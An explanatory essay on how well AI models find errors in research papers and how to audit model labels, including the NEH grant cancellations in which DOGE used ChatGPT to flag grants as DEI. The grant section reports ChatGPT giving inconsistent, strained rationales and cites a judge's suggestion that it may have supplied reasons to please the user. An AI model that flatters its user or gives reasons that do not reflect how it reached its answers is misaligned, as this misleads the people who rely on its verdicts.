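Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, wanted to check 1,000 economics papers on public policy that AI had written for their research project. They listed error types in the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and tested how well models could find such errors. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them in early 2025. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026.

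That 99% comes from papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, and a carelessly written paper may well contain several. The models' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated. With well-calibrated scores, about 90% of the flags given 90% confidence would be right, and an auditor could use the scores to decide which flags don't need human review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable for that.

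They also measured precision by having an expert judge whether flags were correct, but the flags came from Codex 5.5, an older model that had the best recall when they selected it. The model with 99% recall may raise more or fewer false flags than Codex 5.5.

A medical study from October 2026, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, reports equally high recall. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) describes the study for the Russian science magazine N + 1. The researchers tested 15 models on clinical research papers. Some came from an earlier experiment in which 607 human reviewers had looked for errors. The rest had the same 14 types of error but were randomised trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

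The models' average detection rates ranged from 53% to 99%, compared with about 27% for people. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, at 99%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 94% and GPT-6 Luna at 86%. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. Both belong to the same family as Claude Opus 5.5, though a fixed key leaves less room for bias than an overall rating would.

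Гоменюк gives no figure for false alarms. A fixed key can show which known errors a review caught, but not whether its other criticisms are right, so a model that listed 50 complaints about every paper could score very well. The human figure also comes from an earlier experiment, so people and models did not necessarily work under the same conditions.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers, acknowledges this problem: "Recall is now measurable; precision is not." To measure precision, experts would have to check every flag by hand. The paper adds that nobody knows which errors are common in real empirical papers, so testers can't plant a realistic mix.

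### A test that also counted false alarms

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran 12 reviewing systems on altered and unaltered copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors in the altered copies, ranging from typos and slightly misquoted values to citations that reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

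Their own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning errors. It combines several models, reads the cited papers, and uses code and algebra software to check numbers and formulas. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A recall figure therefore describes a particular model with a particular prompt and shouldn't be applied to AI reviewers in general.

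For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often. For the stronger systems combined, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

Precision may have been below 90% even though the false-positive rate was below 10%, because flags that the adjudicators considered ambiguous counted towards the total but not as false. The rate also covers only the clear-cut claims in each review, since a model dropped the tentative ones before the adjudication. The adjudicators were mostly other models, supported by software checks, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags. People checked the results for only one paper, and only to see whether the models had correctly scored the detection of planted errors. The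 mathematics figures are a useful warning, but an expert might have classified some of those flags differently.

### When real errors are rare

A checker that finds nearly every planted error can still produce mostly false flags when it reads published papers. Let *r* be its recall, *e* the average number of real errors per paper, and *f* the average number of false flags per paper. Then:

precision = *r* × *e* ÷ (*r* × *e* + *f*)

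Suppose a checker finds 99% of major errors and raises one false flag for every five papers. The table shows what would happen if it read 1,000 papers.

| Real major errors in 1,000 papers | Errors found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one planted in each paper) | 990 | 200 | 83% |
| 100 | 99 | 200 | 33% |
| 20 | about 20 | 200 | 9% |

The checker's recall and number of false flags are the same in every row, and only the number of real errors changes. With 20 real errors, an expert would check about 11 flags to find each one. Perfect recall would hardly help, because the 200 false flags would remain. Halving the false flags would raise precision from 9% to about 17%. Rare targets lowered precision in the same way when Kataoka and colleagues screened abstracts on sepsis.

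One false flag for every five papers may be optimistic. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built raised 53 false flags in 60 papers, or nearly one per paper, although not all of these would have been about major errors. Its precision was still 83% because the papers contained so many real mistakes. An audit that looks only for major errors has fewer real mistakes to find, so its precision may be lower.

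### Economic theory and mathematics

In economic theory and mathematics, an expert can often settle whether a flag is right by working through the paper's argument. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a reviewing tool called Refine to check four published papers in economic theory. Each contained an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. The error in one of them, a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, had gone unnoticed for about 40 years.

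According to the June 2026 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?*, ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Toda concludes that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that AI cannot yet refute economic theory on its own.

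The test is small, and its results could overstate or understate the models' ability. Some models' training data may have included discussions of the errors, which would make those models look better than they are. Toda also knew where the errors were, so the guidance may have revealed more than an ordinary reader's could.

Newer models have done well on mathematics papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and long had doubts about. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged the proof of Theorem 17 as faulty and explained that the paper had wrongly described the kernels of certain maps (which elements each map sends to the same place).

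Five out of five is encouraging, but a checker with a precision of only 70% would still get five flags in a row correct about one time in six. The exercise also doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

*AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes a much larger check. Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from mathematics preprints and search for a counterexample to each, a specific case in which the theorem fails. The table shows how serious the findings were.

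| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Of the earlier papers, 64% contained a theorem that was false as literally stated, but nearly half of those papers had only a gap in wording that a sympathetic reader would fill without noticing. The rate of major errors was about 6%.

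The post says that each counterexample was verified, but not whether a person or a model checked it. That matters because a counterexample is strong evidence only if it meets all the theorem's conditions, and a model that overlooks one could produce a convincing but irrelevant case.

The fall in major errors is also uncertain. A rate of 1.5% among 137 papers means two papers, compared with about eight at the earlier rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The post suggests that authors had already used AI to check their drafts and had fixed what it found, which fits what many mathematicians have told Gehrunger. It also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. In that case, part of the fall would be due to models missing more errors rather than to better papers.

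### 872 claimed errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer claimed in a widely shared post on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. According to the post, the audit had indexed about 150,000 papers and examined 50,000 for issues. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, looked into these claims. Durrett's *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) argues that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes, which experts could spot quickly.

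The large totals make the audit look more thorough than it was. The auditors ran a shallow screen on the 50,000 papers for problems such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. The 872 claimed major errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 that the auditors added later. That check produced about 1.3 flags per paper, whereas dividing 872 by 50,000 would wrongly suggest fewer than two per 100 papers.

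Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to check a few of the flags on familiar papers. The first concerned a 2015 paper that compared simulated galaxies with real ones. Larger galaxies tend to have a higher proportion of heavy elements, and the paper claimed that its simulations matched how this relation had changed over time. Astronomers estimate the amount of heavy elements from a galaxy's light, using conversion formulas called calibrations, which can give different answers. According to the audit, the match depended on mixing calibrations for different periods.

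Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and did not consider it an error. The audit's suggested correction was barely readable and put too much weight on a single calibration, something astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. According to Durrett, Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticised the claim, so Torrey was not simply defending a favoured result.

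Torrey's comment that the flag was not an error, "let alone a moderate one", suggests that the audit had rated it as moderate. If so, the 872 "major errors" included flags that the audit had rated below major.

Durrett also discusses the fourth flag, on a 2018 paper about how to simulate supernovae. The audit alleged that part of the paper's method contradicted its claim to conserve momentum exactly. This kind of flag is more promising than one about whether simulations agree with observations, because an expert can work through the equations and see whether the total momentum stays the same, while how close a match counts as agreement is partly a matter of judgement.

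These objections cast serious doubt on the headline, but they don't show what share of the 872 flags is wrong. Torrey looked at only a few, all on familiar papers. To estimate precision, specialists would have to check a random sample, as Bianchi and colleagues did with their 60 papers. The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If specialists confirmed half of 100 randomly chosen flags, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

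### What made flags easy to check

The easiest flags to settle gave a location and two contradictory statements. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the text on page 5 gave the number of optimisation steps as 500, but a table on page 10 gave it as 1,000. Anyone can confirm the mismatch in a minute, although only the authors may know which number is right.

Other flags need knowledge from outside the paper. The checker flagged a paper's claim that a dataset had 30 million pairs of phrases, when it had about 0.3 million. Nothing in the paper contradicted the claim, and the checker had no search tool, so it must have relied on its training. The human reviewer confirmed the flag, but had to know or look up the dataset's true size.

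The strongest evidence against a theorem is a counterexample. One paper claimed that its method always gave different graphs different representations, where a graph is a set of points and the links between them. The checker correctly identified a faulty step in the proof, but a theorem with a faulty proof may still be true. The human reviewer showed that this one was false, using two graphs that each had two unconnected points. The points had the values 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. The reviewer chose a rule, allowed by the theorem, that swapped 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The method pools the values from before and after this step, so both graphs ended up with 0, 1, 2 and 3 and had the same representation.

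A precise reason also makes a false flag easier to dismiss, whether or not the reason is faithful to how the checker reached its judgement. Bianchi and colleagues found that the checker's reasoning usually made PDF conversion errors easy to recognise. When the checker objected to a rate of 1/*n*, for example, a reviewer could open the original PDF and see that the conversion had dropped a square root.

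Auditors can also build checks into the pipeline, but they may have to make them compulsory. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to a preprint server. In the astrophysics test, it never retrieved a cited paper and found 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, which always tries to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models already contained enough information about the cited papers.

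An audit that keeps only easily checked flags will miss some important faults. Bianchi and colleagues excluded the choice of experiments from the start, although a badly chosen comparison can damage a paper's conclusion more than a wrong number in a table. All the systems in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* struggled with errors of omission. For faults like these, an auditor may need two or more specialists to judge each flag, and should report how often they disagree.

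## What people do with a model's reasons

The experts who checked flags in published papers set out to test them, and a precise reason often helped them dismiss a false flag. Most people who read a model's reasons are instead trying to get through many documents, and they may read only the reason before they accept the verdict.

### More confidence, but no better judgement

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. People estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

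The researchers also reworded the explanations to sound more or less certain, depending on the model's internal confidence. This made people better at judging the model's accuracy and telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Readers don't get this help from a model that sounds equally sure of its judgement of every paper.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who answered questions with help from a model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

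Rationales are of little use to an auditor if they increase reliance on right and wrong verdicts alike. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and a reader who sees no rationales accepts 70% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. The reader accepts 56 right verdicts and 14 wrong ones. If rationales raise both rates to 80%, the reader accepts 64 right verdicts and 16 wrong ones. One in five accepted verdicts is wrong in both cases, but with rationales the reader looks into only four of the errors instead of six.

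### Seeing the model's label first

A model's label can sway people even without a reason attached. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people produce over 7,000 labels for texts in tasks where more than one answer was defensible. Some saw a model's suggested labels and others worked alone. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People also adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed.

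Labels that people produce with a model's help can corrupt an evaluation of that model. When the researchers used such labels as the right answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly, because people had partly copied its answers. The same could happen when experts read the model's argument while judging whether its flags are correct, as the reviewers did in the audit of 2,500 AI papers. An expert checking a sum is probably harder to sway than a crowdworker making a subjective choice, but none of these experiments tested expert reviewers on research papers.

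Explanations help in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right.

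A reader can quickly check a flag that cites two contradictory numbers with a page reference for each, but not a reason that depends on an undefined term, however short that reason is.

### One question about 1,162 grants

A US lawsuit has produced a detailed record of officials acting on reasons of the second kind. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated how far each grant awarded since January 2021 promoted these subjects, as high, medium, low or "N/A".

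In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh joined the review from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. Neither had any experience of assessing humanities projects. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how Fox took the grants that the staff had rated "N/A", pasted each one's short description from the NEH spreadsheet into ChatGPT, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

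The prompt called for a factual response of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified to being unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. Cavanaugh considered the spreadsheet descriptions thorough enough.

This prompt has several weaknesses that researchers have found in model judges. The model had to answer before explaining, so the written explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The length limit left almost no room to state a criterion. The wording was also much broader than the question the staff had answered, since a project can relate to DEI without promoting it.

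According to the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, Fox submitted 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. Fox then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT flagged all 1,057, but that total includes grants that the staff had flagged themselves.

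Neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged some 400 to 460 grants, depending on whether one uses the court's or the plaintiffs' counts. If all of these were among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered yes for roughly 700 to 760 of the 1,162, or more than 60%. NEH staff had already judged all of those grants unrelated to promoting DEI. The disagreement doesn't prove that ChatGPT was wrong, because it had answered a different question, but it was a clear reason to look at the grants themselves.

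### A heating system and an anthology

The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a grant of $349,000 to replace its heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its proposal, as Rogelberg quotes it, spoke of "a better preservation environment for the varied collections it houses". ChatGPT answered yes, on the grounds that better preservation conditions served "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences", and added the tag "#DEI". (The whole reply ran to about 155 characters, so ChatGPT did not keep to the limit either.)

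The passages that Rogelberg reports mention varied collections and access to them, but not diverse audiences, so ChatGPT seems to have made the link to audiences itself. It also applied the idea unevenly. It flagged only two of 11 grants for such equipment, though better preservation presumably helps visitors in the other nine places too. It flagged the second of the two, at a museum in Vermont, for "addressing environmental sustainability in cultural heritage preservation".

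*In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short stories by Soviet Jewish authors, is a harder case because ChatGPT's reason accurately described the book. It wrote that the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR". Whether this makes the book DEI depends on how DEI is defined, and the people involved defined it differently.

Fox counted as DEI any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. Harriet Murav, one of the book's two translators, rejected the idea that Jews belong in that category, and told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that university DEI efforts are not aimed at American Jews (*Lawsuit says DOGE used ChatGPT to flag Jewish-themed humanities grants as ‘DEI’*). Two readers who held these different definitions could both accept ChatGPT's reason in full and still reach opposite verdicts on whether the grant was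 DEI.

ChatGPT's answers don't reveal a consistent definition of DEI. ACLS states that ChatGPT never classified a grant as DEI because it involved a white, male or other majority group, which would suggest a rule about minorities. But McMahon cites a grant to restore a house in Albany that ChatGPT flagged for celebrating the culture of the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". That reason is accurate too, but few readers would find it a convincing reason to call the grant DEI under any definition.

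Two grants about veterans resemble the label swaps that researchers use to find hidden influences. One would have funded discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered yes, saying the project would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. The other offered war-themed literature to veterans, serving troops and the public in West Texas. ChatGPT answered no, saying "this initiative focuses on veterans".

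The reason given for the no also applied to the first project, so it can't explain why the two answers differed. McMahon concludes that the difference was race, which is the obvious reading. But the projects also differed in other ways, and nobody reran the descriptions with only the veterans' ancestry changed.

### From the reason to the cancellation

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that the staff had flagged, the column contained only a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement. The spreadsheet showed a yes and a reason beside each grant but did not indicate that a chatbot had supplied many of them. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, received the spreadsheet and did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

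McDonald did read some of the reasons critically. In an email on 1 April 2025, McDonald urged Fox to spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Later, under oath, McDonald said that some of the reasons lawyers presented as examples made no sense. One described a plan to digitise old anatomical books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

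The rationale column helped McDonald, and later the court, find bad labels quickly when the reasons were obviously weak, as the maze experiments would predict. It was much less useful for catching errors behind sensible reasons. In the email, even McDonald treated the rationale as the test of whether a project involved DEI, although the application contained fuller evidence.

Each step had moved the decision further from the application. The application was reduced to a short description, ChatGPT turned the description into one sentence, and officials used a spreadsheet of these sentences to cancel grants. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh meaningfully reviewed whether the reasons made sense. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

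With ChatGPT, DOGE could have a written reason for every grant even though nobody had thought about most of them. Without it, somebody would have had to write several hundred reasons for adding grants that the staff had cleared, and would have found it hard not to notice that some were about plumbing and air ducts. People might still not have read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE's general approach was to act quickly so that government employees could not stall.

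ChatGPT's labels do not explain all the cancellations. DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants and spared only about 40. A DEI label ruled out a reprieve, but on these figures DOGE also cancelled about nine in ten of the unflagged grants. ACLS reports that Fox and Cavanaugh presumed even unflagged grants from the Biden years to be wasteful unless they suited the new administration. Sasha Senderovich, the anthology's other translator, made a similar point to JTA, calling it "somewhat misleading to get hung up on what they typed into ChatGPT".

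If DOGE would probably have cancelled a grant anyway, "ChatGPT flagged it as DEI" accurately describes how the grant reached the list but only partly explains why it lost its money.

A rationale can help someone contest a decision only if that person sees it, and the grant holders were given yet another reason. One version of the termination letter said that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and gave no project-specific explanation. The first 27 documents that the government gave the court did not mention generative AI. The use of ChatGPT came to light only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. ACLS (2026) has since published many of the exhibits, including the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers.

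### The judgment of 7 May 2026

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grant holders on three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had picked out grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration.
- They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment, because the government had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.
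- DOGE had no authority from Congress to terminate the grants at all.

The government had argued that the terminations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and that it did not have to subsidise every kind of protected speech. It also argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in a different court. On equal protection, it denied having classified grants by protected characteristics.

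The government also argued, by McMahon's summary, that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT and not from the government, since Fox had used the tool only to bring out context and inform the rationales. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had also defended some of the labels under oath, agreeing, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, was DEI because it focused "on a singular race".

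That answer on responsibility seems right whether or not the cancellations were justified. Officials who paste a model's reason into the record of a decision make it their own, even if they don't know how the model arrived at it.

The judgment is less reliable as an account of how ChatGPT reached its answers. On equal protection, McMahon writes that hundreds of rationales make clear that ChatGPT classified grants "solely because" they involved a particular race, gender or other trait. This assumes that the rationales give ChatGPT's actual reasons. Elsewhere, McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please Fox. If so, the rationales did not state what produced the answers.

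There is little evidence for the second suggestion. ChatGPT could have responded to a pattern only if many requests were in the same conversation, and it answered no to at least a third of them. The phrase "relate at all" is probably enough to explain much of the over-flagging, since almost any humanities project has some connection to culture, identity or access. Fox could have tested this easily by running the same descriptions again with a definition and a narrower question.

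The legal outcome doesn't depend on which account is correct. The court treated the rationales as reasons the government had adopted, regardless of what had happened inside ChatGPT. The errors in many of the labels didn't help the government either. On whether a grant concerned DEI, McMahon wrote, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." Even a perfectly accurate classifier with faithful explanations would have led to the same ruling, because the Constitution forbade the purpose for which DOGE used the labels, and DOGE lacked the power to act on them.

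A private foundation that sorted its grants with the same prompt would not face these constitutional claims, but its labels would be just as hard to interpret. It could measure how often they were wrong by first deciding what the label meant, then having specialists check a random sample.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay out the money immediately. The plaintiffs welcomed the ruling. Yinka Ezekiel Onayemi, a lawyer for the Authors Guild, told the Associated Press that the cancellations had been "a direct assault on constitutional free speech and equal protection" (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

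The government appealed on 6 July 2026, a day before the deadline. ACLS told grant holders that the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal, and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July. ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which does not concern the ChatGPT labels.

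## Checking a model's labels without relying on its reasons

An auditor who distrusts a model's reasons can still use its labels. Specialists label a random sample of the papers without seeing the model's output, and the auditor compares the two sets of labels. The comparison shows how far the model's total is off, whatever caused its mistakes. This works for questions about a whole collection, such as what share of the papers report a randomised trial, but it doesn't show whether the label on any unchecked paper is right.

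### Correcting the model's total

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. If a positive label counts as 1 and a negative label as 0, then:

corrected share = model's share over all papers + average of (human label − model label) in the random sample

Suppose a model labels 12% of 20,000 papers positive. Specialists label 500 of the 20,000, chosen at random, and find 25 false positives and 10 false negatives. The model therefore overstated the share of positives in the sample by (25 − 10) ÷ 500, or 3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected share of 9%, or about 1,800 papers instead of 2,400.

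The margin of error depends on the variance of the differences in the sample (0.0691 here) and the variance of the model's labels (0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056):

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.0691 ÷ 500 + 0.1056 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.023

The corrected share is therefore 9%, plus or minus about 2.3 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 hand-labelled papers, so running the model on more papers would hardly reduce it.

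Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning, which corrects the value for each checked paper:

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of being checked

Unchecked papers keep the predicted label, which in the simplest version is the model's label. Each paper in the example had a 1 in 40 chance of being checked, so each false positive found in the check gets a value of 1 − 40 = −39 and each false negative gets 40. The total is 2,400 − (25 × 40) + (10 × 40) = 1,800, as before. A value of −39 means nothing for a single paper, but researchers can use these values in a regression, for example to compare countries or years.

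Neither method assumes the model's errors are random. Egami and colleagues show that their method works in large samples no matter how biased the labels are, as long as auditors know each paper's chance of being checked and no paper's chance is zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the model must also produce its labels independently of the checked sample. If auditors reword the prompt until the model agrees with the specialists on those 500 papers, the sample will understate the model's errors on the rest, so they should settle the prompt on other papers first.

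### Why the sample must include papers the model rejected

In the example, the model labelled 60 of the 500 papers positive, and 35 of those labels were right. It labelled the other 440 negative, but 10 of those were real cases. At the same rates, the whole collection would contain about 1,400 real cases among the model's 2,400 positives and another 400 among the 17,600 papers it labelled negative.

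An auditor who checked only the positives would find a precision of 58% and conclude that 7% of the papers were real cases. Checking all 2,400 positives would give an exact count of the real cases among them, but it would not reveal the 400 that the model missed, because the results would be the same whether it had missed none or 4,000.

The auditor can sample the two groups at different rates. If the auditor checked 250 papers from each, an error among the positives would represent about 10 papers and an error among the negatives about 70. If the error rates stayed the same, the margin would fall to about 1.8 points.

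### When the model's labels add precision

The specialists found 45 real cases among the 500 papers, so their labels alone also give an estimate of 9%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The basic correction reduces the margin only to 2.3 points, about the same as labelling another 70 papers by hand would. The model labels 93% of the papers correctly, barely more than the 91% it would get by always answering "negative".

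The model's labels reduce the margin of error much more when the model makes fewer mistakes. With 5 errors in the sample instead of 35, the margin would be about 1 point, which would take about 3,400 labels to reach by hand alone. The model's labels also help more when real cases are common. If half the papers were real cases and the model still made 35 errors, the margin would be 2.4 points with the model and 4.4 without it.

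Auditors can also give the model's labels less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out this version for yes-or-no labels:

tuned share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share over all papers − model's share in the sample)

If the sample has a larger share of model positives than the whole collection, it probably also has too large a share of real cases, so the formula lowers the estimate. A weight λ of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic correction. The best weight in the example is about 0.55.

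Chen and colleagues compare these methods with the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which researchers have used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction uses estimates of the model's recall and specificity. The table applies their formulas to the example, with 500 hand labels in every row.

| Method | Margin (points) | Hand labels needed for the same margin without a model |
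|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 | 330 |
| Hand labels alone | 2.5 | 500 |
| Basic correction | 2.3 | 570 |
| Tuned correction | 2.0 | 830 |
| 250 papers from each group, weighted | 1.8 | 990 |

According to *PPI++* (2023), the tuned correction is essentially never worse than hand labels alone when the sample is large. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few hand labels, the basic correction can do worse than those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15 labels for its software. An audit of rare faults needs many more, since 15 papers from the example would contain only one or two real cases.

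### Wrong conclusions from mostly right labels

Small labelling errors can distort results more when researchers compare groups. Suppose 10% of papers have some fault in both 2015 and 2025, but the model finds 60% of the cases in the older papers and 90% in the newer ones. Even with no false positives, its labels would show a rise from 6% to 9% when the true rate had not changed. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

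In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often using a model's labels instead of human ones changes a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each model's. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion based on a model's labels counted as wrong if they showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

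The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, which was hardly better than the rate of about 53% for random labels. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where none existed, missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%. Newer models would probably do better, but on some tasks even models with excellent accuracy led to a wrong conclusion about half the time.

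Researchers could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations. Still, the seven best models alone could produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

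Some of the prompts differed only in wording. Baumann and colleagues found that general features of a prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, explained very little of the risk. So no style of prompt reliably protects researchers from it, even though rewording a prompt can change a particular result. Readers who see only the final prompt can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

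With 100 human labels and no model labels, the researchers found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Correcting the estimates also reduced false differences, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between avoiding false differences and detecting real ones.

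This need not contradict the finding that a tuned correction is never worse than hand labels alone, because that finding concerns precision in large samples, while Baumann and colleagues counted whether results crossed a significance threshold. An auditor can calculate the margin with and without the correction, but should decide beforehand which estimate will be the main result.

### Asking several models

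People often replace hand labels with the majority answer from several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as right.

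Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if they all make the same errors (φ = 1). The average correlation in the experiment was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

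The panel judged about 72.0% of the pairs correctly, and its best single member about 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though an auditor would need hand labels to know which model was best. Even unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models' errors had been independent.

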